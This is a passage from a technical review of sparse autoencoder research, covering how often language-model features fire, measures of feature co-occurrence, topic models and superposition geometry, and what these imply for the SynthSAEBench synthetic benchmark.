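Nobody can count how often a language model's features fire, so researchers count latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by frequency. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, they measured a slope of −0.74 with 16,000 latents and −0.57 with 32,000. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found steeper slopes of −1.00 to −1.20 on Gemma-2-2b, with a sharper drop among the rarest latents. But they counted over only 100,000 tokens, and a latent with a firing probability of 0.00001 fires on average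 once in that many, so their figures are weak evidence about the tail.

The share of firings that an autoencoder misses depends heavily on the exponent of the power law. Suppose a model has a million features whose frequencies follow a single power law, and an autoencoder tracks the 16,384 most frequent. It misses 8% of all firings if the exponent is 1.2, 29% if it is 1, 67% if it is 0.74 and 83% if it is 0.57. The measured exponents vary too much to determine how much an autoencoder misses.

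Counts are more useful than slopes for comparison with SynthSAEBench. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and grouped the latents by frequency. They also matched latents from separate training runs and measured how similar the paired directions were.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents in Pythia-160M | Similarity between runs | Features in SynthSAEBench-16k |
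|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | about 12,300, all above roughly 470 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | about 3,900 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 | about 180 |

The last column is an estimate from the benchmark's published settings. Over 16,384 ranks, an exponent of 0.5 reduces frequency by a factor of 128, but the drop from 0.4 to 0.0005 is a factor of 800. The program must therefore shift the curve as well as stretch it, which makes the tail steeper. Exclusion among siblings then removes more firings. Calculating with both steps gives an average of about 34 features per sample, which matches the published figure, and a slope of about −0.9 between ranks 100 and 10,000, which is within the range measured on Gemma.

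So the benchmark's problem is that it lacks rare features, not that its nominal exponent is 0.5. If the Pythia latents in the middle band are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 60% of all latents fire less often than the benchmark's minimum of 0.0005. The true features probably extend to even lower frequencies, because an autoencoder can't show the frequency of a feature it missed. But absorption can make a parent feature's latent fire less often than the feature itself.

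The benchmark's maximum of 0.4 is easier to defend. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many latents that fire very often reflect something meaningful in the model. When they removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned few latents that fired this often.

### The ceiling on the firing correlation

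The ceiling of 0.30 in the earlier example of a parent and child exists because two features can't fire together more often than the rarer one fires. If feature $i$ is the rarer one, $p_{ij}$ is at most $p_i$, and putting this into the formula for the firing correlation gives

$$\phi_{\max} = \frac{p_i - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_j)}{p_j(1-p_i)}}.$$

If both features are rare, their maximum firing correlation is close to $\sqrt{p_i/p_j}$, so if one is 100 times rarer than the other, their correlation can be at most about 0.1. For the benchmark's extreme frequencies of 0.0005 and 0.4, the correlation can only range from −0.018 to 0.027.

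The same correlation coefficient can therefore describe very different relations. For example, if two features each fire with probability 0.0005 and their firings have a correlation of 0.02, each fires in 2% of the cases where the other does, which is about 41 times as often as chance. If the second feature instead fires with probability 0.4 and the correlation is still 0.02, it fires in 84% of the cases where the rare one does, or about twice as often as chance.

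Dividing by the ceiling makes positive correlations easier to compare:

$$\frac{\phi}{\phi_{\max}} = \frac{P(j \mid i) - p_j}{1 - p_j}$$

This ratio is 0 for independent features and 1 when the rarer feature always implies the more common one. In the example, it is 0.02 for the equally rare pair and 0.73 for the unequal pair.

Because of the ceiling, a method that groups features by correlation tends to group features of similar frequency, even when a rare feature is more closely tied to a common one.

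### Four measures on one table

Researchers who study rare word pairs usually use other measures. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the lift, so it is 0 for independent features and, in base 2, rises by 1 each time the lift doubles. In 1993 the computational linguist Ted Dunning proposed a likelihood ratio for rare events. It compares the observed counts $O$ with the counts $E$ expected under independence, in four cells (both features fire, only the first, only the second, neither):

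$$G^2 = 2\sum_{\text{cells}} O \ln\frac{O}{E}$$

Here are four invented pairs in a million samples. The two features in each pair are equally frequent.

| | Common pair | Rare pair | Very rare pair | Rare pair, never together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firings of each feature | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Firings together | 12,000 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected if independent | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
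| Firing correlation | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.10 | −0.001 |
| Lift | 1.2 | 20 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information (bits) | 0.26 | 4.3 | 13.3 | −∞ |
| Likelihood ratio | 470 | 83 | 17 | 2.0 |

The firing correlation is nearly the same for the common pair and the rare one, although their lifts are 1.2 and 20. Lift and pointwise mutual information rank the very rare pair far above the others, based on a single joint firing. The likelihood ratio ranks that pair below the other two positive pairs, because the ratio measures the evidence for a relation and one joint firing is little evidence. This also means that the ratio doesn't measure how strong the relation is. With ten times as many samples and the same rates, the ratio would be ten times larger, while the other measures would stay the same.

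For a single pair, a likelihood ratio above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The pair whose features never fire together is below this threshold, consistent with the earlier calculation on exclusion between rare features. The very rare pair is well above it, but among 134 million such pairs, about 13,000 would show a similar coincidence even if every feature were independent.

A generator needs a measure of how strongly two features are associated, such as lift or the probability of one feature given the other. The likelihood ratio can help identify which of these estimates are reliable.

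### What 200 million samples can show

In the benchmark's 200 million training samples, a feature with a firing probability of 0.0005 fires about 100,000 times. Two independent features with this probability fire together about 50 times, give or take 7. That is enough to estimate the lift to within about 30%.

A feature with a firing probability of 0.00001 still fires about 2,000 times in 200 million samples. But two independent features this rare fire together on average once in 10 billion samples, or 0.02 times in 200 million. Suppose all 16,384 features were this rare and independent, so that every pair had a true lift of 1. About 2.7 million of the 134 million pairs would fire together at least once. Their estimated lift would be 50 or more, and the estimated lift of every other pair would be 0.

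A table of firing correlations hides this problem because the estimates look very precise. For independent features, the standard error of a correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.00007 here, whatever the frequencies. For two equally rare features, dividing that error by their firing probability gives the standard error of the lift, which is 0.14 when the probability is 0.0005 and 7 when it is 0.00001.

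Strong positive relations are much easier to find. If two features with a probability of 0.00001 accompany each other in 32% of their firings, as in the earlier topic example, they fire together about 640 times. Even five joint firings would rule out chance across all 134 million pairs, so the data would reveal most pairs that accompany each other as little as 0.5% of the time. The data can't show whether a very rare pair is independent, weakly related or exclusive. Most entries of a full matrix are for such pairs, but the differences between these cases have little effect on the training data.

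These figures again assume independent samples. In text, all five joint firings might come from one document, so counting documents instead of tokens would be safer.

A researcher can also estimate fewer numbers, such as the roughly 410,000 weights of a rank-25 matrix instead of 134 million separate entries. A feature with a probability of 0.00001 fires alongside one with a probability of 0.01 about 20 times by chance, so its relations to common features are easier to measure than its relations to other rare ones. This approach works if the common features capture what makes the rare ones occur together.

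### Which features autoencoders miss

In the simplest theory, an autoencoder learns features in order of frequency. Michaud and colleagues assume that each feature needs one latent and has a fixed strength and a direction at right angles to all the others. A latent for feature $i$ then lowers the loss in proportion to the feature's frequency $p_i$, so $N$ latents lower the loss most by tracking the $N$ most frequent features, and a wider autoencoder adds the next most frequent ones.

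Synthetic experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that autoencoders don't learn features strictly in order of frequency. They made ten clusters of 80 features, with cluster frequencies that followed Zipf's law, and drew the eight active features of each sample from a single cluster. They then trained autoencoders with 80 latents. If features were learned strictly in order of frequency, all 80 latents would have gone to the most common cluster. Instead, a cluster's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.4, which gives about 38 latents to the most common cluster and one or two to the rarest. Common features still get more than their proportional share, but an autoencoder can cover part of a rare cluster before it covers all of a common one.

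An autoencoder may also use latents on common features that have more than one dimension instead of on rare features. If a feature's values lie on a circle, for example, the autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by placing more latents around the circle. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common feature of this kind took up so many latents that an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The effect mostly disappeared in their training experiments when the feature's strength varied, which is more realistic.

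Their model predicts this crowding only if frequencies fall steeply enough. They write the firing probability as proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and crowding requires a positive $\alpha$. They take the Gemma Scope slopes to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, but under their formula, slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 make $\alpha$ negative. If those slopes describe the true features, crowding shouldn't occur. The steeper slopes found by Peter and Søgaard would still allow it.

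Having enough latents isn't sufficient, because rare features are also slow to learn. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that for an isolated feature, ordinary gradient descent reduces the error in its direction at a rate proportional to its firing probability:

$$\text{error}(t) = \text{error}(0)\,e^{-\eta p t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the training time. A feature at the benchmark's minimum probability therefore takes 800 times as long to learn as one at its maximum, and a feature with a probability of 0.00001 takes 40,000 times as long. Adam, the optimizer that most researchers use, reduces this gap by adjusting the size of its updates, but under simplifying assumptions the ratio is still at least the square root of the original.

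Vafaii and colleagues built an autoencoder, BeFOND, whose updates approximately divide out the firing probability. They tested it on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one per feature, and measured its F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of the features. BeFOND scored higher than every other type of autoencoder they tried. After about 2 million samples, in which a feature with the minimum firing probability fires about 1,000 times, it scored 0.28. Two versions with ordinary gradients still scored lower than that after about 200 million samples. The researchers tuned each version separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK autoencoder.

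On Gemma-2-2b, increasing the width from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents raised the accuracy with which a single latent detects a concept from 0.771 to 0.789 for BeFOND. The gain was only about 0.006 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. This suggests that ordinary training makes poor use of extra latents, although the test concepts weren't chosen for rarity.

More data should help for the same reason. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed their inputs nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of their latents closely matched a latent in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Rarity probably explains part of the mismatch, since a feature with a probability of 0.00001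 fires only about 50 times in 5 million tokens.

An older remedy is to train on specialised data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes autoencoders trained on one field, such as physics papers, with a loss that gives extra weight to badly reconstructed samples. They captured more of the field's rare concepts than general autoencoders did. If a concept occurs only in physics and physics is 1% of a general corpus, training on physics alone makes the concept 100 times more frequent. The problem also occurs outside language. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an autoencoder for bird photographs had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have.

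Even when a rare feature has a latent, the latent may not fire reliably. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active per token. As they raised this number from 32 to 128, the rate for rare latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497, while the autoencoder's width made almost no difference. Rare latents were often close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording could stop them from firing. "Rare" here means a firing probability between 0.005 and 0.05, which is at least ten times the benchmark's minimum. Huang and colleagues left rarer latents out of these averages because they fired too few times to measure.

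Unreliable latents also distort measured co-occurrence. If two latents each miss half of their features' firings, independently of each other, they fire together only a quarter as often as the features do. For rare features, this halves the firing correlation but leaves the lift unchanged.

### Can one set the frequencies separately?

The correlation matrix does not restrict how often each feature fires. The thresholds set the firing probabilities separately from the matrix, and the software accepts any list of probabilities, so a researcher who wants a longer tail can lower the minimum to 0.000001.

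Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested lower frequencies by multiplying every firing probability by the same factor, and the ranking of autoencoder types stayed broadly the same. This result is reassuring, but uniform scaling doesn't lengthen the tail, because rare features become no rarer relative to common ones.

A longer tail would also barely change the standard scores. The scores for directions and detection are averages over latents or their best matches, so missing the other 12,288 features doesn't lower the scores of an autoencoder with the recommended 4,096 latents, except where those features disturb the latents it has. The test with 16,384 latents is better suited to this question, though its rarest features are still more common than most Pythia latents.

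A longer tail also changes the effect of the matrix. At a Gaussian correlation of 0.05, two features with a firing probability of 0.00001 have a lift of 2.6, compared with 1.7 at a probability of 0.001. For the rarer pair, this lift raises the expected number of joint firings in 200 million samples only from 0.02 to 0.05, so most such pairs never fire together in training, with or without the correlation. To keep rare features that share a topic together, the researcher would have to raise their Gaussian correlations, as in the earlier topic example. The matrix therefore has to be chosen to suit the frequencies, even though the frequencies can be chosen without it.

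## How do topics make groups of features appear together?

A topic changes the firing probabilities of many features at once. An article about a trial is likely to mention a judge, a verdict and a lawyer, while an article about a football match usually mentions none of them. The features for "judge" and "verdict" can fire together without any direct link between them, because the topic of the trial makes both more likely, along with hundreds of other features.

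### Topic mixtures

The earlier examples had a single topic that was either present or absent. In general, each sample has one of $K$ hidden topics, and topic $t$ occurs with probability $\pi_t$. Feature $i$ fires with probability $a_{it}$ under topic $t$, and features fire independently of each other given the topic. A pattern of firings $\mathbf{z}$ then has the probability

$$P(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \pi_t \prod_i a_{it}^{z_i}(1-a_{it})^{1-z_i}.$$

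Features that are independent within every topic can still be dependent overall, and the law of total covariance gives the amount. Within topic $t$, features $i$ and $j$ fire together with probability $\text{Cov}(z_i, z_j \mid t) + a_{it}a_{jt}$. Averaging this over the topics and subtracting $p_i p_j$, where $p_i = \sum_t \pi_t a_{it}$, gives

$$\text{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = \sum_t \pi_t\,\text{Cov}(z_i, z_j \mid t) + \sum_t \pi_t\,(a_{it}-p_i)(a_{jt}-p_j).$$

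The first sum is the average dependence within topics, which is zero in a topic mixture. The second is positive when the two features tend to be more common in the same topics.

Suppose that half of all samples come from court reports and half from sports reports, with these invented firing probabilities:

| | Court reports | Sports reports | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mentions a judge" fires | 10% | 2% | 6% |
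| "Mentions a verdict" fires | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Both fire | 1% | 0.04% | 0.52% |
| Both would fire if independent | 1% | 0.04% | 0.36% |
| Lift | 1 | 1 | 1.44 |

Within either kind of report, a sample that mentions a judge is no more likely than any other to mention a verdict. Over all samples, the two features fire together 1.44 times as often as they would by chance. Each feature's probability of firing is 0.04 above its average in court reports and 0.04 below it in sports reports, so the covariance is $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ and the firing correlation is about 0.028. A feature with the opposite preference, such as "mentions a goal", has a covariance of −0.0016 and a lift of 0.56 with each of them.

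Narrow topics have much stronger effects. If two features fire only within one topic, and that topic covers a share $q$ of all samples, their lift is $1/q$, or 100 for a topic that covers 1%. If there were 100 equally common topics and each feature fired in only one, about 1% of pairs would share a topic and have a lift of 100, and the other 99% would never fire together. Most real features can fire at some low rate in many topics, but a mixture of many narrow topics will still generally produce a few strongly positive pairs and many slightly negative ones. SynthSAEBench's random matrix instead makes about half of all pairs moderately positive and half moderately negative.

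A topic mixture can also express exclusion among any number of features. For example, ten languages can be ten topics, with each sample belonging to only one. A mixture is worse at expressing nesting, where a child feature fires only when its parent does. Parent and child fire independently within a topic, so the parent has to fire in *every* sample of any topic in which the child can fire. That is reasonable for "in French" and a French idiom, but "starts with S" and the word "short" would need a topic of their own.

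The second sum in the formula has one term per topic, and the deviations from the average cancel out across topics, so $K$ topics produce covariances of rank $K - 1$ at most. With 100 topics and 16,384 features, a researcher has to set about 1.6 million firing probabilities instead of values for 134 million pairs. SynthSAEBench's low-rank matrix similarly reduces the number of values to set. But the two models can differ in how often larger groups of features fire together. In the earlier example of ten features from one topic, the Gaussian model matched every pair but made all ten fire together about 1,000 times too often.

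### Why words come back

Topics persist within a document, so a word that has appeared once is much more likely to appear again than its overall frequency suggests. This pattern is called burstiness. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured it by splitting Associated Press news stories in half and counting how often the second half contained a word, first over all stories and then over those whose first half contained it. In the 1990 stories, "hostages" appeared in both halves of 638 stories, in only the first half of 505, in only the second half of 557, and in neither half of 76,787. The second half therefore contained the word in 1.5% of all stories, but in 56% of those whose first half contained it.

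| Word (1990 stories) | Second halves with the word | The same, if the first half has it |
|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.06% | 90% |
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% |
| John | 6.8% | 18% |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but "Kennedy" is over five times as likely to recur. Distinctive names and technical terms generally repeat much more than ordinary first names and function words, though even "except" recurs about three times as often as expected by chance.

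Independent draws would give much lower numbers than these. If a word had the same probability at every position, and 0.6% of equally long stories contained it, only about 0.3% of the stories containing it would use it more than once. For "Noriega", which appears in roughly 0.6% of stories, Church estimates about 75%.

Church also found that the chance of a second mention hardly depends on how frequent the word is. If we treat a word's presence in the first half of a story and its presence in the second half as two features, the chance of finding the second given the first stays about the same for rarer words, as in the earlier topic mixture. Under a Gaussian threshold with a fixed correlation, that chance would fall as the features became rarer.

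Some words repeat for reasons unrelated to groups of words. Someone writing a story about Noriega, for example, has to keep using his name. To separate this kind of repetition from the effect of topic, Church looked up other stories similar to the first half of each story, and took words that appeared in those stories but not in the first half. These words also became more likely in the second half, though less so than words that the first half had already used. So a topic makes a whole group of words more likely, and a word that has already appeared becomes more likely still. A mixture with a few hundred broad topics would miss this further increase. To give "Noriega" a 71% chance of returning, it would need topics about as narrow as single news stories.

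To make rare features recur within a document, a synthetic generator has to draw the topic once per document instead of separately for each token.

### The same choice in topic modelling

About twenty years ago, statisticians who model documents had to choose between a correlation matrix and explicit groups. They started from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), published in 2003, in which a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Srivastava and Sutton (2018) summarize its steps in *Variational Inference In Pachinko Allocation Machines*. For each document, the model draws topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of shares that sum to 1. For each word, it picks a topic according to these proportions and then a word according to the topic. A document can therefore be 70% about genetics and 30% about disease, whereas a simple mixture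 would give it only one topic.

Words are strongly dependent in this model, but topics are not. Under a Dirichlet distribution, topic proportions are nearly independent, with a slight negative correlation because they have to sum to 1. Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A correlated topic model of Science*, objected that this is unrealistic, since an article about genetics is more likely to be about disease as well than about X-ray astronomy. Their correlated topic model replaces the Dirichlet distribution with correlated normal variables, one per topic:

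$$\boldsymbol{\eta} \sim \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}, \mathbf{\Sigma}), \qquad \theta_k = \frac{e^{\eta_k}}{\sum_l e^{\eta_l}}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the document's share of topic $k$. The covariance matrix $\mathbf{\Sigma}$ determines which topics tend to have large shares in the same documents. When fitted to articles that the journal *Science* published from 1990 to 1999, about 57 million words, the model predicted unseen documents better than LDA did.

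This is close to what synthetic generators for features do, but Blei and Lafferty estimated the matrix from text and applied it only to topics. The topics themselves accounted for the dependence between words, so the matrix wasn't needed to explain why thirty legal terms appear together.

Even so, the matrix soon drew criticism from Li and McCallum (2006). Responding to an earlier version of the model in *Pachinko Allocation*, they pointed out that the matrix holds only pairwise correlations and grows with the square of the number of topics. They imagined a four-topic collection in which cooking often occurs with health, while health, insurance and drugs often occur together. A matrix can record that each pair among the last three is positively correlated. But it has no separate number for documents that discuss all three, so it can't distinguish this collection from one in which each document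 discusses only two topics.

Their alternative, pachinko allocation, groups topics under super-topics. The four-level version has a root node, super-topics, ordinary topics and words. For each document, the model draws a set of proportions at the root and at each super-topic. It then generates each word by following a path from the root down to the vocabulary, like a ball falling through a machine in pachinko, a Japanese arcade game. A topic can belong to several super-topics. Health, for example, can be grouped with cooking under one and with insurance and drugs under another. LDA is the special case with three levels and no super-topics.

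Li and McCallum compared the models on 1,647 abstracts of machine learning papers. Five people judged 25 pairs of similar topics, one from each model, and a majority preferred the pachinko topic in 16 pairs and the LDA topic in nine. The judges unanimously preferred the pachinko topic in five pairs and the LDA topic in none. Pachinko allocation also predicted unseen abstracts better than the correlated topic model, but this is weaker evidence about pairwise correlations than it seems, because the two models also used different fitting methods. The objection about size had little force at this scale, since 50 super-topics with 100 topics below them need 5,000 weights and a covariance matrix for 100 topics has 5,050 distinct entries. Pachinko allocation needs substantially fewer parameters only when topics outnumber super-topics by more than two to one.

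A year later, Blei, who had helped develop the correlated topic model, repeated the objection with Li and McCallum in *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation* (Li, Blei and McCallum, 2007). The paper described the correlated topic model as a pachinko graph with one upper node for every pair of topics. Under this description, a matrix is also a set of groups, but every group has exactly two members.

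### Correlated features in *Toy Models of Superposition*

Dependence also affects where a network puts its features. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with small autoencoders that had to store several features in two dimensions. In their artificial correlated sets, all features fire together or none does, though each has its own random strength. In their artificial anticorrelated sets, at most one feature fires at a time. Both are extreme topic mixtures. The correlated set is a topic that, when present, always switches on all its features, and the anticorrelated set works like the ten languages.

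With two sets of two correlated features, the network stored the features in each set at right angles, so they didn't interfere. With two sets of two anticorrelated features, it stored those in each set in opposite directions, where the output ReLU can remove the interference. With three correlated pairs, two dimensions didn't have room for right angles within every pair, so the network placed the features in each pair side by side. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were almost at right angles to each other, and the interference was mainly between the two sets.

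How often the features fired also mattered. When the features in three correlated pairs fired less than about 5% of the time, the network gave each of the six its own direction. As they fired more often, one pair after another collapsed into a single direction for the sum of its two features, and above 25% all three had collapsed. That direction is the pair's first principal component, along which its values vary most. Elhage and colleagues concluded that superposition and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of greatest variance, are complementary strategies, with sparsity favoring superposition and correlation favoring PCA.

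### Bag-of-words superposition

These sets are much simpler than anything in text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues kept the small autoencoder but took the features from real documents. They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and made one feature for each of the 10,000 most frequent words, after removing words such as "the" and "of". Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature fires if its word appears anywhere in them. This gave 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples. Consecutive samples overlap heavily, so they contain far less independent text than the same number of separate samples would.

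The autoencoder compresses the 10,000 features into $m$ dimensions and tries to recover them. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of word $i$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum is the interference from other words. In the usual account of superposition, this interference is noise, so the network should keep directions as far apart as possible and use a negative offset $b_i$ with the ReLU to remove what remains. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can also help, and they call this constructive interference. If "December" often appears with "Christmas", a positive product between their directions lets "December" add evidence for "Christmas" when both are present.

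The clearest case is an autoencoder without the ReLU. The best such network with $m$ dimensions projects the data onto the top $m$ principal components of the covariance matrix. If a few components account for most of the variance, as they tend to in text, related words can share directions with little added error. Sharing also requires smaller weights. The projection's squared weights add up to only $m$. Filtering out interference requires each stored word to have a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of stored words. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors sharing.

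#### Months and Beatles

The months of the year show this effect. In Wikipedia, January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the other months follow the same pattern. When the researchers applied PCA to the 12 month features, the first two components arranged the months in a circle. They then trained a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, and PCA on its learned directions gave the same circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. A decoder without a ReLU explained 98% of the variance of the months, so the network had stored them in a way that doesn't need the ReLU's filtering. Other researchers had already found such circles in language models.

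Words about the Beatles show constructive interference and filtering working together. When the researchers gave the network "Beatles" as the only active word, it recovered almost nothing. In real samples, the network explained over half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction for 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles". In similar passages without the word, the negative offset and the ReLU kept the network from reconstructing it.

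How the network stores a word depends partly on the word's frequency. In a model with 800 dimensions, the researchers counted a word as stored if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. The 522 most frequent words passed with a linear decoder. Another 4,073 passed only with the ReLU, and the remaining 5,400 or so presumably passed with neither. Even poorly reconstructed words ended up near related ones. With 200 dimensions, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups, though the network could only partly recover many of them. A word's direction can therefore reflect which words it appears with, even when the network has stored little about the word itself.

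The grouping by meaning weakened as the number of dimensions grew, but returned when the researchers added weight decay. It also appeared in data from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and in a small transformer trained to list the words seen so far.

#### Why the toy sets looked different

Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlated features end up side by side when there are too few dimensions, so the two papers agree on the basic mechanism but differ in how far their data can be compressed. In an artificial pair, the two features always fire together but with independent strengths, so the difference between them carries a good deal of variance, and storing only their sum makes them indistinguishable. The twelve months, by contrast, can share two main components and still occupy twelve different positions on the circle.

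Prieto and colleagues also reproduced the circle with synthetic data, using what amounts to a topic mixture with a continuous topic. For each sample, they drew a hidden time of year as an angle, and each month then fired independently with a probability that depended on how close it was to that angle. An autoencoder with a ReLU stored the 12 months as a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it stored them as opposite pairs, as in the earlier toy models, and with 12 it put them all at right angles to one another. The months had no direct links to one another in this data, so the shared season alone produced the pattern.

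### A point in favor of the matrix

Much of this geometry depends only on covariances. The best linear autoencoder is the same for any two data sets with the same firing probabilities and covariances, even if larger groups of features fire together at different rates. A Gaussian threshold model that matched how often each pair of words occurs together in Wikipedia would therefore reproduce the circle of months in PCA, and very likely in the linear autoencoder too. A matrix with random entries has no features that correspond to months, so it would produce a circle only by accident.

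Some of the unrealistic behavior of current benchmarks may come from using random correlation matrices, rather than from using correlation matrices at all. One could test this by fitting a Gaussian threshold model to the Wikipedia samples, generating artificial samples from it, training the same autoencoder on each set, and comparing the learned directions.

There are three reasons to expect an imperfect match. First, a valid Gaussian matrix that fits every pair may not exist, as happens with exclusive features. Second, the covariance is not enough for the 4,073 words that need the ReLU, because whether the network wrongly outputs "Beatles" depends on how many related words appear together when "Beatles" is absent. Third, a Gaussian model fitted to the pairs would make large groups of rare, related words appear together too often, which could change how much filtering the network learns.

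The remaining reason is that some geometry has nothing to do with co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on the 1,000 most populous American cities to predict whether one city lies north, south, east or west of another. Every pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged them as a map because coordinates are useful for the task, so even an accurate model of co-occurrence would not produce that map. The researchers call such features value-coding because they store a quantity, such as latitude, rather than just the presence of something.

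### Clusters of latents in language models

Words in Wikipedia are only a substitute for a language model's features. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for groups in the model itself. They passed 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of an autoencoder's roughly 16,000 latents fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped the latents by how often they co-occurred, without using their directions.

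When the researchers asked for two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they asked for three, the English group split into one for short texts and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The method always returns as many groups as the user requests, so the number of groups is not a finding, but the groups do match recognizable kinds of document.

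Latents in the same group also tended to have similar directions. The agreement between groups based on co-occurrence and groups based on direction was 954 standard deviations above chance. A classifier that predicted a latent's group from its direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These numbers rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how close the agreement is. Of the five co-occurrence measures tested, firing correlation matched the directions best. The researchers did not explain why the pattern forms, but constructive interference is a plausible reason, since it places features that occur together near each other.

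If so, a realistic generator would need feature directions that match the co-occurrence, as well as a better correlation matrix. SynthSAEBench chooses the directions separately from the matrix, so features that often fire together are no closer in direction than other features. In Gemma, they seem to be closer.

#### Tokens and passages

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), counted latents that fire on the same *token* and found much less grouping. They studied autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 49,152 latents, and for Gemma-2-2b. Most latents were close to independent, and a small fraction formed clusters. Many pairs fired together less often than independent latents would, and some much more often. A mixture with many narrow topics would produce roughly this lopsided pattern, but so could other causes.

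The length of the passage explains much of the difference between the two studies. If a topic covers 1% of a corpus, and two features each fire on 1% of its tokens and nowhere else, independently of each other within the topic, their firing correlation over single tokens is about 0.01. If a feature instead counts as firing when it fires anywhere in a block of 256 tokens, and each block has a single topic, then each feature fires in about 92% of the topic's blocks and the firing correlation rises to about 0.92. The lift is 100 in both cases. Prieto and colleagues saw a similar trend in their data, where fewer principal components explained 95% of the variance when passages were longer.

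Each sample in SynthSAEBench represents one token. If a researcher fitted a correlation matrix to text by estimating firing correlations from documents or paragraphs, then used it for single tokens, features from the same topic would fire together far too often.

The fraction of latents in clusters also depends on the method. Clarke and colleagues scored each pair of latents by dividing the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one does. They then discarded weak links until no cluster had more than 200 members. If a rare latent fires only when a common one does, the pair still scores low. Many latents that look isolated may therefore fire only alongside a more common one.

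Clusters on single tokens often came from the meaning of a phrase rather than the topic of a document. In Gemma, latents for "some of" and "all of" fired together on phrases in between, such as "many of", with strengths that depended on the quantity. In GPT-2 small, latents for different uses of "how" fired together when the use was unclear. The clusters became smaller and rarer as the autoencoders became wider, which suggests that coarse latents jointly represent meanings that have their own latents in a wider autoencoder. A matrix fitted to latents would therefore depend on the width of the autoencoder as well as the text.

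*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that the whole set of active latents is a meaningful unit of analysis. In a toy model with synthetic inputs, the active set behaved like a simple collection of separate features. In natural text, controlled changes to a passage's meaning did not change the set as people would intuitively expect.

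## How does dependence between features change with context?

Context can change how often features fire without changing how they depend on each other. For example, features for "judge" and "verdict" fire more often in court reports than in sports reports, but their dependence is the same in both. Context can also change the dependence, so that two features occur together more often than expected by chance in one kind of text and less often in another. A correlation matrix computed over both kinds of text then averages the two relationships and may not describe either.

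### Attraction in code, repulsion in prose

Take the features "begins a line" and "is a verb". Lines of code often begin with a verb, such as "return", "print" or "import", but lines of prose rarely do. Suppose that half of all tokens come from code and half from prose, with these invented figures:

| | Code | Prose | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Begins a line" fires | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Is a verb" fires | 10% | 10% | 10% |
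| Both fire | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Lift | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
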